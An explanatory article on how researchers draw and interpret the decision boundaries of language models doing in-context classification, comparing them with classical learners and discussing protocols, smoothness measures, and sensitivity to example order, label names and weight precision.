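# What Decision Boundaries Reveal About How Language Models Generalise, Compared with Classical Classifiers

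## Learners, their assumptions and the boundaries they draw

A classifier is a rule that gives every possible input a label, such as spam or not spam for an email, or blue or red for a point on a plane. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. On a plane, the boundary is usually a line or a curve, which you can see by colouring each point according to its label. Two classifiers trained on the same examples can have quite different boundaries.

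Since 2024 researchers have been plotting decision boundaries for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. A prompt can list labelled points and end with an unlabelled one, and the model will supply the missing label, so it has a decision boundary too. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) proposed treating a model used this way as a machine learning algorithm, and they compared its boundaries with those of standard methods trained on the same kind of task. The boundary is interesting because most of it runs through regions with no examples, where its course depends on the learner.

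### Why examples alone never settle the answer

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of a bowl of oatmeal that is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight possible bowls. Someone has tried six of them and disliked all six. Of the remaining two, both could be tasty, neither could be, or just one or the other could be, and all four possibilities fit the six tastings. A learner that predicts "neither" gets both bowls right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases, and none right in the last. Every other prediction has the same tally.

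Wolpert and Schaffer proved the general version of the no free lunch theorem in the 1990s. Under this theorem, every learner's accuracy on unseen examples averages 50% over all binary classification problems (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*).

The No Free Lunch average gives equal weight to every possible labelling. Under that weighting, past examples carry no information about new ones, which would make the choice of learner pointless. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has justified the weighting. Without it, they keep a weaker claim, that any learner working from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. Goldblum and colleagues challenge the weighting with evidence from real datasets. Random labels have no description much shorter than a plain list of them, but for most of the datasets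 they tried, a trained network let them compress the labels well below the length of that list. Real problems have structure, and a learner whose assumptions suit that structure can beat chance. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this mathematically. A learner's performance outside its training set is governed by how well a vector representing the learner lines up with one representing the world, as measured by their inner product.

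Those assumptions are the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one prediction for unseen inputs when the data allow several. "Bias" here does not imply a fault. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out an argument, originally Putnam's, that no computer program can be a learner without bias, one that would eventually learn every pattern a computer could produce. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the program gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate that sequence, but the program never learns to predict it.

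A learner's bias can be a hard restriction or a soft preference. A restriction rules some solutions out, so a method limited to straight lines will never draw a circle. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference that rules nothing out and only favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. Its running example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the order of the term. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, and the penalty selects the straight line. If the data bend, the fitted polynomial also uses higher-order terms.

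### A prompt as a training set

In-context learning means predicting from labelled examples placed in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters. Their prompts typically contained 10 to 100 examples of a task, followed by an unfinished case for the model to complete. Fine-tuning, the usual practice until then, adjusts the weights, typically on thousands of examples. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still describes in-context learning as a frozen model conditioning its output on a few input-output pairs.

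In machine learning theory, a learning algorithm is a function that takes a set of labelled examples and returns a classifier. A language model prompted with labelled examples fits that description. The examples $S = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)\}$ stay fixed in the prompt, and only the query $x$ varies. The model gives each candidate label $y$ a probability $P(y \mid x, S)$, and choosing the most likely label at every $x$ defines a classifier. With another set of examples, the same frozen weights produce another classifier.

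The prompts of Zhao and colleagues list pairs of whole numbers, each with a label such as "Foo" or "Bar", and any standard method can train on the same pairs. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) applies the idea to text, giving nearest neighbours and logistic regression the same examples as the language models. The comparison works even though the language model has no training step, because nearest neighbours, among the simplest of the classical methods, has none either. It stores the examples and looks them up when a query arrives.

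Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it saw in training. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) examined both task performance and the model's internal activations, and concluded that in-context learning is more than memorisation of the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm. Drawing a decision boundary doesn't require settling this question, because the boundary records only which labels the model outputs, not how it computes them.

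The bias also comes from different sources. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard learners take two inputs, the data and a class of hypotheses, so the user picks the bias along with the method. A language model's bias emerges from its architecture and from training on a vast body of text, and nobody selects it as an input or lists it in a specification.

There is good evidence that language models have inductive biases. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3 reliably favours simpler number sequences, that larger versions do so more strongly, and that even GPT models with random weights share the preference. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work closer to classification, which used underspecified prompts where more than one feature could explain the labels. GPT models systematically favoured some features, such as the sentiment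 of a text, over others, such as lexical markers. Neither finding is enough to predict which label a model will give to an arbitrary point on a plane. Classical learners are useful reference points because people can infer their biases more or less directly from their design.

### Six classical learners

Nearest neighbours assumes that points close together share a label. To classify a query, it finds the $k$ closest examples and takes a majority vote. The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library that implements all the methods described here, calls this "non-generalizing learning" because the method builds no general model of the data. With $k = 1$, the boundary consists of straight pieces, each midway between two examples with different labels, and a single example whose label differs from those around it gets its own region. A larger $k$ lets the surrounding examples outvote it.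 According to *Nearest Neighbors*, from an early edition of the scikit-learn manual, the method often succeeds where the true boundary is very irregular.

Logistic regression makes the much stronger assumption that each feature pushes towards one label at a constant rate, whatever the values of the other features. It computes a weighted sum, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The boundary lies where the sum equals zero, which on a plane is always a straight line. If one class surrounds the other, logistic regression on the raw coordinates will misclassify many points, however many examples it has.

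A support vector machine (SVM) in its basic form also draws a straight line, but it chooses the one with the widest empty margin between the classes. Only the examples at the edge of the margin, the support vectors, determine where the line goes. For a curved boundary, the user supplies a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the radial basis function, $\exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2)$. Zhao and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.2. At that value, two points one unit apart score 0.82 and two points five units apart score less than 0.01, so each support vector mainly affects the boundary near it. The resulting boundary is a smooth curve that can close into a loop around one class.

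A decision tree assumes that a few thresholds on single features separate the classes. It splits the examples at some value of one feature, then splits each part again. The boundary is therefore made of horizontal and vertical pieces, like a staircase, and a tree needs many splits to approximate a straight diagonal border. Zhao and colleagues capped their trees at a depth of three, so each tree could divide the plane into at most eight rectangles.

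The small neural network in their comparison, a multi-layer perceptron, has two hidden layers of 256 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. A network of this size can represent a very wide range of boundaries, so its bias is mostly soft. In practice, the boundary tends to be a fairly smooth curve. Retraining from different random starting weights can shift it, especially where examples are sparse.

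A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Conditioning it on the data shifts probability towards functions that agree with the examples. Its kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated, and the kernel's length scale is the distance over which outputs stay similar. For classification, the function's value becomes the probability of one label, and the boundary lies where that probability is one half. With a short length scale, each example affects only nearby predictions, so the boundary bends tightly around individual points, much as it does with nearest neighbours. A long length scale makes the boundary curve more gently.

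A Gaussian process can have different biases depending on its settings, and so can most of the other learners. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) therefore compares a language model with 252 configurations of classical learners.

scikit-learn's *Classifier comparison* plots the boundaries of several of these learners side by side on synthetic datasets, but warns that the intuition from these plots may not carry over to real data. With many features, for instance, a straight boundary separates classes more easily, and simple linear methods may generalise better than flexible ones.

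### Five points and three learners

A dataset of five points is enough to make the learners disagree. Two points are blue, at (1, 1) and (1, 3), and three are red, at (5, 1), (5, 3) and (1.5, 2). The red point at (1.5, 2) is close to the blue points and far from the other red ones.

A query at (1.1, 2.1) is closest to the stray red point, 0.41 away, so 1-nearest-neighbour returns red. The next two nearest examples are the blue points, 0.91 and 1.10 away, so 3-nearest-neighbours returns blue by two votes to one. A decision tree can separate the classes with one split at 1.25 on the first feature, halfway between 1 and 1.5. It labels everything to the left of the split blue, including the query.

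For a query at (2, 2.5), the same three examples are closest, in the same order, and the two nearest-neighbour learners again return red and blue. But this point lies to the right of the split, so the tree returns red.

| Learner | Label at (1.1, 2.1) | Label at (2, 2.5) | Examples fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-nearest-neighbour | red | red | 5 of 5 |
| 3-nearest-neighbours | blue | blue | 4 of 5 |
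| One-split tree | blue | red | 5 of 5 |

The only error 3-nearest-neighbours makes is on the stray red point, which its two blue neighbours outvote. That might be a defect, or it might be sensible if the point was mislabelled, but we cannot tell which from the five examples. 1-nearest-neighbour and the tree both fit all five points perfectly, yet they classify the first query differently.

The tree's boundary is a vertical line at x = 1.25. The 1-nearest-neighbour boundary is a vertical line at x = 3, halfway between the outer columns of points, except where a red wedge extends from that line to a tip at (0.25, 2). With three neighbours the wedge disappears, and the boundary stays between x = 2.5 and x = 3 over the height of the data.

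A linear SVM that allows no training errors also puts its boundary at exactly 1.25 on these five points, because that gives the widest margin, although nothing in its design favours splitting on a single feature. If the blue point at (1, 3) is moved to (0.5, 3), the SVM's line tilts but the tree's does not change.

Suppose a language model receives the five original points in its prompt, and then each of the two queries in turn. Answering red to both would match 1-nearest-neighbour, and answering blue to both would match 3-nearest-neighbours. Blue then red would match both the tree and the SVM, and red then blue would match none of the four. Because two queries can exclude a learner without identifying one, researchers query a whole grid of points and compare the resulting maps to find out which of these learners' assumptions, if any, a language model's behaviour resembles.

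## How a decision boundary is drawn from a language model

A grid map shows the labels that a classifier gives to a regular grid of query points, with one colour for each label. For a support vector machine, a few lines of code produce the map almost instantly. A language model takes more work, because each grid point has to be written into a prompt as text and a label read from the model's output. Different ways of doing this can change how smooth the boundary looks.

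### From examples to a coloured map

Zhao and colleagues began with artificial tasks whose true boundaries they knew. They used scikit-learn to generate clusters that a straight line can separate, a small circle inside a large one, and two interleaving half-moons. Each prompt had equal numbers of examples from the two classes.

The prompt contains the labelled pairs of numbers, the query, and an instruction to answer only "Foo" or "Bar". One reason to prefer nonsense words is that meaningful labels, such as "safe" and "toxic", could sway the model regardless of what the examples show.

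The query points form a grid over the range of the examples. With $G$ values per feature, the values of feature $j$ are

$$x_j = x_j^{\min} + i\,\frac{x_j^{\max} - x_j^{\min}}{G-1}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, G-1,$$

where $x_j^{\min}$ and $x_j^{\max}$ are the smallest and largest values of that feature among the examples. If a feature runs from 1 to 99 and $G$ is 50, the values are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 99. The grid contains every combination of these values across the features.

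A grid map shows only the range covered by the examples. In the five-point dataset above, 1-nearest-neighbour has a red wedge with its tip at (0.25, 2), but no example has a first coordinate below 1, so the map would cut off the tip. It can also omit details finer than the grid spacing.

With $d$ features, the grid has $G^d$ points. Zhao and colleagues set $G$ to 50, so a map of two features takes 2,500 queries. Three features would take 125,000, and ten would take almost $10^{17}$. For inputs with many features, researchers can map a flat slice instead. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) does this for image classifiers, with 2,500 equally spaced points on a plane defined by three images. A slice shows only the part of the boundary that lies in its plane.

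The last step is to get a label from the model's output. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every possible next token a raw score called a logit. Zhao and colleagues matched each label to one token and chose the label whose token had the larger logit. Some other token, such as a line break, might have a higher logit still, but this method compares only the label tokens. For the closed models GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, they used the token the model generated.

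Logits also show how close the decision was. If only the two labels are counted, a logit lead of 0.2 for "Foo" gives it a probability of 0.55, and a lead of 3 gives it 0.95. A two-colour map shows both cases in the same colour. Researchers who have the logits can instead shade the map by probability, or by entropy, which is highest when the labels are equally likely. Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, studied entropy for half-moon points written as text, and split it into a part from ambiguous data and a part from the model's own limitations. They plotted both parts against model size and against how much they had altered the data, not over a grid of query points.

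### Separate queries and joint labelling

Garnelo and Czarnecki used a different protocol for their two-dimensional maps. They gave 60 labelled points to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to label a 20 by 20 grid in four prompts of 100 points each. The model answered with one line per point, giving the point's index and label.

They left the temperature, which controls randomness, at its default of 1, so the model drew each token according to its own probabilities. They labelled the grid ten times, shuffling the order of the grid points each time but keeping the 60 examples fixed. They then gave each point the label it had received most often.

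| | Separate queries (2024) | Joint labelling (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 8 to 256 | 60 |
| Grid | 50 by 50 | 20 by 20 |
| Query points per prompt | 1 | 100 |
| Readout | larger label logit, or generated token for closed models | list of labels sampled at temperature 1 |
| Runs per map | 1 | 10, with a majority vote |
| Prompts per map | 2,500 | 40 |

Joint labelling, where the model labels many points in one call, is much cheaper. Garnelo and Czarnecki mapped 20 tasks ten times each with 800 calls in total, and the input text cost about $9.60. Labelling one point per call would have taken 80,000 calls.

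### How the protocol affects smoothness

When each grid point is queried separately, the model labels it using only the examples and that point, without seeing its answers for neighbouring points. If (41, 63) and (43, 63) get different labels, the difference comes from how the model responds to those two prompts. Choosing the label with the larger logit can exaggerate such differences. Where the logits are almost equal over a wide area, slight variations decide each label, and the plot shows a scatter of both colours.

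In joint labelling, each query point shares the prompt with 99 others, and the model predicts each label from text that includes the labels it has already written. That could make the map smoother, for example if the model applies one rule to the whole list. It could also add errors that depend on a point's place in the list.

Evidence of such position effects comes from document search. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) compared the scores that models give passages judged one at a time with those they give passages judged in batches. GPT-4o's batched scores stayed close to its individual ones. For two other models, Sonnet and Nova Pro, batched scores were typically far lower than individual ones except at the very front of the batch. When the passages were split into smaller batches without being shuffled, scores could peak at the start of every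 batch.

A similar effect on a 20 by 20 grid would be easy to mistake for a real boundary. If the grid were read row by row, each chunk of 100 points would cover five rows, and the map would show horizontal bands unrelated to the examples. Shuffling the points turns the bands into scattered errors, which a vote can reduce. Asking the model to be careful seems to be a poor substitute for shuffling. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), models had to find the majority label among 2,000 instances in one prompt, and reminding them to consider every instance changed accuracy only slightly.

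Garnelo and Czarnecki tested whether the number of labels per prompt matters. On 11 datasets, the model's accuracy was 64.3% when it labelled a whole test set at once, 63.4% with half of the set per prompt and 63.1% with a quarter. This suggests that batch size has little effect on accuracy within that range. But joint labelling could still change the shape of a boundary, because accuracy can stay the same while the model gets different points wrong. The datasets also all had four or more features, and the study did not test one point per prompt.

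Sampling also adds roughness to the map. Suppose the draws are independent and the model gives the more likely label a probability of 0.9 at every point of a 20 by 20 grid. A single run would give about 40 of the 400 points the other label, so the map would look speckled even though the probabilities are the same at every point. Comparing logits avoids this because it always picks the more likely label.

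A majority vote over ten runs comes close to the same result, leaving fewer than one wrongly coloured point on average. When the more likely label has a probability of 0.55, however, the vote still returns the other label 38% of the time if a coin toss settles ties, not much better than the 45% of a single run. Voting therefore cleans up the areas where the model is confident, but leaves some speckle near the boundary and any error that recurs in most runs. The voted map is usually smoother than the map a user would get by asking once.

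The boundaries in the 2024 maps are jagged, while those in the 2026 maps closely resemble the boundaries of distance-based learners. The models are about two years apart, but the two teams also used different protocols, so the difference in boundaries is not enough on its own to conclude that newer models generalise more smoothly.

### Putting numbers on the shape

Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye. Simple measures would make maps easier to compare, and researchers have used some on other kinds of neural network map. Their use below on in-context classification is only an illustration.

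One measure is the share of neighbouring pairs of grid points whose labels differ. A $G$ by $G$ grid has $2G(G-1)$ pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours. Another measure is the number of connected regions, where a region is a set of points with the same label that you can cross by moving between neighbours. This count directly measures fragmentation, or how much each class is split into separate patches. A third measure, stability, is the share of points that keep their label when the researcher repeats the procedure.

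For the five-point dataset used earlier, the grid with $G = 5$ covers first coordinates from 1 to 5 and second coordinates from 1 to 3. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier labels the grid points as follows.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 3 | blue | blue | red | red | red |
| y = 2.5 | blue | red | red | red | red |
| y = 2 | red | red | red | red | red |
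| y = 1.5 | blue | red | red | red | red |
| y = 1 | blue | blue | red | red | red |

Of the 40 neighbouring pairs, 8 differ in colour. There are three regions, one red and two blue. If a second run turns (4, 2) in the interior and (5, 3) in the corner blue, six more pairs differ, because (4, 2) has four red neighbours and (5, 3) has two.

| Map | Neighbouring pairs that differ | Regions |
|---|---|---|
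| One-split tree | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 2 |
| 1-nearest-neighbour | 8 of 40 (20%) | 3 |
| 1-nearest-neighbour, two points changed | 14 of 40 (35%) | 5 |

Stability between the two nearest-neighbour maps is 23 out of 25, or 92%, which seems high given that the change increased the number of regions from three to five.

The region count can also mislead because it depends on where the map ends and on what counts as a neighbour. The map shows two blue patches, but they join just off its edge, to the left of the wedge's tip, so they are a single region on the full plane. A 5 by 5 chequerboard has 25 regions if only horizontal and vertical neighbours count, but two if diagonal ones count as well.

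The share of differing pairs depends on the grid spacing. A straight vertical boundary gives 2.6% on a 20 by 20 grid and 1.0% on a 50 by 50 grid, so the figures from the two protocols would not be directly comparable. Independent random errors add about the same share at any spacing, but they produce more isolated patches as the number of points grows.

*Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* counted regions in the predictions of image classifiers, averaging over 500 planes for each network. As the networks grew, the average count closely followed their test error. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) measured both the number of regions and the share of neighbouring points with different answers. They took an input for which a language model's top two next tokens were almost tied, and shifted the model's internal representation of that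 input by up to $10^{-8}$ in each of two directions. One such plane had 861 regions, and 16% of neighbouring points on it had different answers.

Shifts that small mainly expose rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Two prompts containing different numbers are normally much further apart, so this experiment is not evidence that rounding causes large patches on a grid map. Rounding could still change the label where the logits are nearly equal. Lower precision makes this more likely, and Zhao and colleagues ran their open models at 8-bit precision to save computing power.

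Stability is closely related to churn in ordinary machine learning, which is the extent to which predictions change when someone trains the same network again. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found substantial churn in image classifiers, even on images they classified correctly, and examined how much of it came from taking the top label when the probabilities had barely moved. Labels on a grid map may change between runs for the same reason. In-context learning involves no retraining, so the researcher has to choose what to vary. Repeating a logit readout on an identical prompt should change almost nothing. Garnelo and Czarnecki's ten runs varied the sampling and the order of the queries, but they could not reveal any sensitivity to the order of the examples.

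### The boundary as a tie between outputs

A grid map locates the boundary only to within one grid step, and only for a short list of labels. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, define it for any prompt and any output. A prompt $x$ lies on the boundary if two different outputs tie as the most probable. To measure how far a prompt is from a tie, they take the most probable output $y_1$ and the runner-up $y_2$ and compute

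$$\Phi(x) = \big(\log P(y_1 \mid x) - \log P(y_2 \mid x)\big)^2.$$

This decision potential is zero on the boundary and grows as the model favours one output more strongly. Its values across all prompts make up the decision potential surface.

When each label is a single token, the difference in log-probability equals the difference in logits. A lead of 0.2 for "Foo" over "Bar" gives a potential of 0.04, and a lead of 3 gives 9. The surface contains the same information as a map shaded by probability, provided "Foo" and "Bar" are the model's two most likely tokens. If a line break is the most likely token, the potential measures the gap between the line break and the second most likely token, while the logit readout still compares "Foo" with "Bar".

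Longer outputs make the definition very hard to apply. Liang and colleagues calculate that a Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and sequences of up to 32,768 tokens has about $10^{169{,}790}$ decision regions. Their approximation samples $K$ outputs, computes the probability of each, and uses the two most probable ones in the sample. The result is exact if the sample contains the true top two. When these have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, that happens with a probability of at least

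$$1 - (1 - p_1)^K - (1 - p_2)^K.$$

If two labels have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, both appear in ten samples 99.7% of the time. If the second label has a probability of only 0.001, it does not appear in 1,000 samples 37% of the time. For short labels, the method therefore works best close to the boundary, where the two probabilities are similar.

Liang and colleagues also give a broader error bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Its proof looks unsound, because it applies Hoeffding's inequality, which concerns averages, to the maximum of a sample. Their experiments support a more modest guarantee that, with 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 with 90% confidence, measured against an estimate from 20,000 samples. Because the potential is a square, an error of 64 could make a prompt exactly on the boundary look like one where the top output is almost 3,000 times as likely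 as the runner-up.

Temperature does not move the boundary for one-token labels, since it divides both logits by the same number. But it can change which of two long outputs is more probable, because turning logits into probabilities involves a normalising constant at each step, which depends on the tokens already written. Liang and colleagues extend the one-token argument to whole sequences, where it does not hold.

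Sampling also fails for very long outputs. For responses from Llama-3.1-8B averaging about 7,500 tokens, the mean probability of the top response was roughly $6 \times 10^{-13}$. Liang and colleagues recommend analysing such outputs one token at a time, which makes the method similar to the logit readout.

### Why the maps of text tasks say little about text

Zhao and colleagues also drew maps for six text classification tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and news topics. Text has no natural position on a plane, so they started with embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent each text's content. They reduced each list to two coordinates with t-SNE, a plotting method designed to keep similar items close together. The prompt contained these coordinates instead of the text, so Llama-3-8B never read the sentences and labelled only pairs of numbers, as in the artificial tasks.

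The resulting maps were jagged too, but they show little about how the model generalises from one text to another. t-SNE can place texts from different classes on top of each other, or split one class into several islands, so the coordinates may require an irregular boundary even if the texts are easy to tell apart. Most of the grid points also correspond to no text, because t-SNE only assigns positions to existing items and cannot turn a new position into a sentence. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that any such reduction introduces confounding factors. At most, the maps show that the boundaries are also irregular for arrangements of points other than scikit-learn's three shapes.

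Liang and colleagues plot their surfaces with a similar method, UMAP. They give the model the actual prompts, compute the potential for each one, and only then use UMAP to position the prompts in the plot. This order is safer because the values at those points do not depend on the projection, although the shapes of the regions between them still do.

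## Irregular boundaries and what changes them

Zhao and colleagues introduced grid maps of language models in June 2024 and presented them at the NeurIPS conference that December. Their main finding was that the models' decision boundaries were irregular on every task, including one where a straight line can separate the classes. The finding applies to models from mid-2024 with no added training on tasks of this kind.

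### The maps of 2024

Zhao and colleagues tested the open models Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B (7B means 7 billion parameters), a pruned Llama 2 with 1.3 billion parameters, and the closed models GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They compared these with the decision tree, support vector machine and perceptron described earlier, plus nearest neighbours with $k = 5$. When they compared accuracy, they kept the perceptron but gave the support vector machine a polynomial kernel.

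Given 128 examples from two separable clusters, all six language models plotted side by side had fragmented regions, while the classical learners had much more regular boundaries. The language models also differed a lot from one another, and they did no better on the circle and half-moon datasets.

Larger models did not have visibly smoother boundaries, and even GPT-4o's map was fragmented. This is weak evidence about size, because the models also differed in training data and design. Only the two full Llama 2 models make a fairly clean comparison, and the larger is less than twice the size of the smaller. Llama-2-7B's map also stayed fragmented when the number of examples increased from 8 to 256.

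Accuracy, however, tended to rise with the number of examples. Larger models also tended to be more accurate, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model was often the worst. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B rose in roughly the same way as that of the support vector machine and the perceptron.

Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye and say the maps are for "qualitative understanding". Their accuracy curves have error bars from five random seeds, but the maps have no equivalent. "No clear trend" therefore means that they saw no trend when they compared the maps, and they could easily have missed a drop from 60 regions to 40.

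Still, the separable task tells us something about inductive bias, because a single line fits all the examples and a learner with even a mild bias towards simple boundaries should learn one close to that line. These models had no such bias, or it was too weak to show when the inputs were pairs of whole numbers. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3 has a bias towards simple number sequences, but this evidently does not guarantee simple regions on a plane.

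### How an accurate model can have a fragmented map

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the boundary "lacks generalization" even where test accuracy, the usual measure of generalisation, is high. Both can be true because the boundary and the accuracy are measured at different points. The 100 test points come from the same distribution as the examples, so most lie where examples are dense. The grid covers the whole rectangle evenly, including parts where that distribution almost never produces a point.

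Suppose the dense part of the plane takes up 40% of the grid and contains 95% of the test points. A model that mislabels 2% of points there and 25% elsewhere has a test accuracy of

$$1 - (0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.25) \approx 96.9\%.$$

On the grid, the classifier mislabels $0.4 \times 0.02 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 15.8\%$ of the points, or 395 out of 2,500. The map looks bad despite the excellent accuracy, but both are correct.

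In the circle task, even if the outer circle of points touches all four sides of the map, the corners outside it make up about 21% of the area and contain hardly any examples or test points. Calling a label there "wrong" mostly means that it differs from the natural extension of the circles. The labels still show what the learner does without nearby examples, so the corners are useful for studying inductive bias. They matter in practice only if the model will ever receive inputs from there.

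Scattered errors can also make a map look worse than the accuracy suggests. A model that mislabels a random 3% of points is 97% accurate, but a 50 by 50 map of its predictions has about 75 wrongly coloured points, most of them isolated and so counted as separate regions. On a test set of 100 points, the same model would make only about three errors.

A model can handle familiar inputs well and still have fragments in areas with no examples, but fragments among the examples mean that a small change to an ordinary input can flip the answer. The 2024 maps seem to contain both kinds, since one of the experiments below changed the labels in areas right next to examples.

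### Order, label names and precision

Zhao and colleagues tested several changes that do not alter the information in the examples. In one test, they gave Llama-3-8B the same 32 examples in five different orders, and the boundary changed with each order.

Zhao and colleagues also swapped the label names "Foo" and "Bar", which flipped predictions by Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. If the models treated the names as arbitrary, the swap would change the words in the answers but leave every point in the same class. The researchers infer that the models still rely on prior knowledge of what the labels mean.

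A simpler explanation is that the model is biased towards one of the two label words, whatever they mean. Let $e(x)$ be the logit lead that the examples give class A at the point $x$, and let $c$ be a constant logit bias towards "Foo" over "Bar". The total lead for class A is $e(x) + c$ when its name is "Foo" and $e(x) - c$ when its name is "Bar". With $e(x) = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the leads are 1.3 and −0.3, so swapping the names changes the predicted class. If the bias is constant, averaging the two leads cancels it and gives back 0.5.

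The third change was to the numerical precision of the model's weights. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so storing the weights in 4 bits rounds them much more coarsely. When Zhao and colleagues did this to Llama-2-7B, red regions around red examples turned blue. Their plot of the 8-bit model's probabilities shows that the areas that changed most were those where the two labels had been almost equally likely.

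Whole regions changed colour together, whereas independent rounding errors at each point would have produced speckle in both colours. A shift in the model's overall preference for one label would change whole regions in this way, and the same kind of shift could explain part of the effect of order and names.

A change to the prompt could also affect how fragmented a map looks. Suppose the logit for "Foo" minus the logit for "Bar" is 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.1 at five neighbouring grid points, so the map shows alternating colours. If a change to the prompt raises every difference by 0.4, all five points become "Foo", although the difference still varies just as much from point to point. This is only an illustration, but it is a reason to look at the logits before reading much into the number of patches on a two-colour map.

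### What a classical learner ignores

Most of the classical learners would have passed the order and naming tests by construction. Nearest neighbours finds the closest examples wherever they are in the list. The order of the examples also doesn't affect the results of a support vector machine, logistic regression or a Gaussian process, and it affects a decision tree only when there are ties between equally good splits. The perceptron is a partial exception, because it trains on small batches whose order can affect its final weights.

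Rounding the weights to a lower precision changes the learner itself, so it can affect any method, but simpler methods can only change in limited ways. In a logistic regression, rounding can tilt or shift the boundary line but can't break it into pieces.

| Learner | Same examples in a new order | Label names exchanged | Parameters rounded more coarsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | same boundary, apart from ties | same boundary | no fitted weights to round |
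| Logistic regression | same boundary | same boundary | line moves but stays straight |
| Decision tree | same boundary, apart from ties | same boundary, apart from ties | horizontal and vertical pieces move |
| Support vector machine | same boundary | same boundary | curve shifts |
| Perceptron | can change with the order of training | nearly the same boundary | curve shifts |
| Language models of 2024 | boundary changes | predictions flip | uncertain regions change colour |

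These tests are themselves evidence about inductive bias. If a prediction changes when the same examples are presented in a different order, the change must come from something in the learner rather than from the examples.

They also limit how well any classical learner could match the model. Suppose that two orderings of the same examples give maps that differ at a share $d$ of the grid points. A learner that ignores order has only one map for both, and wherever the two maps differ it can match at most one of them. Its average agreement with the two maps is therefore at most

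$$1 - \frac{d}{2}.$$

Suppose a language model is given the same examples in two different orders, and the two resulting decision maps differ at 20% of the points. A learner that ignores order produces the same map both times, so it can match at most one of the model's maps at each of those points. Its average agreement with the two maps therefore cannot exceed 90%. A researcher can calculate this limit from the language model's maps alone, before choosing a classifier to compare it with. The same reasoning applies when the label names are swapped, once the colours on the map are switched back.

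Sensitivity to order can be useful in a language model. In ordinary text, the latest sentence is often the most relevant to the next one, so it makes sense to give it more weight. The same bias is unsuitable for a list of points whose order means nothing.

### How large the order effects are

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how the order of examples in a prompt affects accuracy on text classification, mathematics and general knowledge questions. They tested models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5 nano. For each task, they measured accuracy with ten sets of examples, each in ten different orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 percentage points across orderings of the same set and 2.25 across different sets. Reordering the examples would not change the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

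A standard deviation of two points over ten random orderings typically means a gap of about six points between the best and the worst. The comparison may understate the role of order. Changing the set of examples also changes which ones are in the influential positions, so the 2.25 probably includes some order effect.

Larger models tended to be more stable, although GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to the order of examples than to which examples were chosen. The best ordering for one mathematics dataset was no better than a random ordering on the other, so a universal rule for arranging examples is unlikely.

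Some evidence suggests that ordering has little effect. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports that, for text classification and linear regression, the standard deviation across orderings is only about 11% of the mean loss, and treats this as minor. That seems fair for predicting average performance. But average performance and accuracy both reveal little about a boundary, where a small shift in the logits is enough to change the label.

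Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, ran an experiment much closer to the 2024 maps. Each point had three whole-number coordinates and was labelled "Above" or "Below". The four kinds of dataset included half-moons and circles, with a random number as the third coordinate. They tested the same examples in three orders: random, nearest to the query last, and nearest to the query first.

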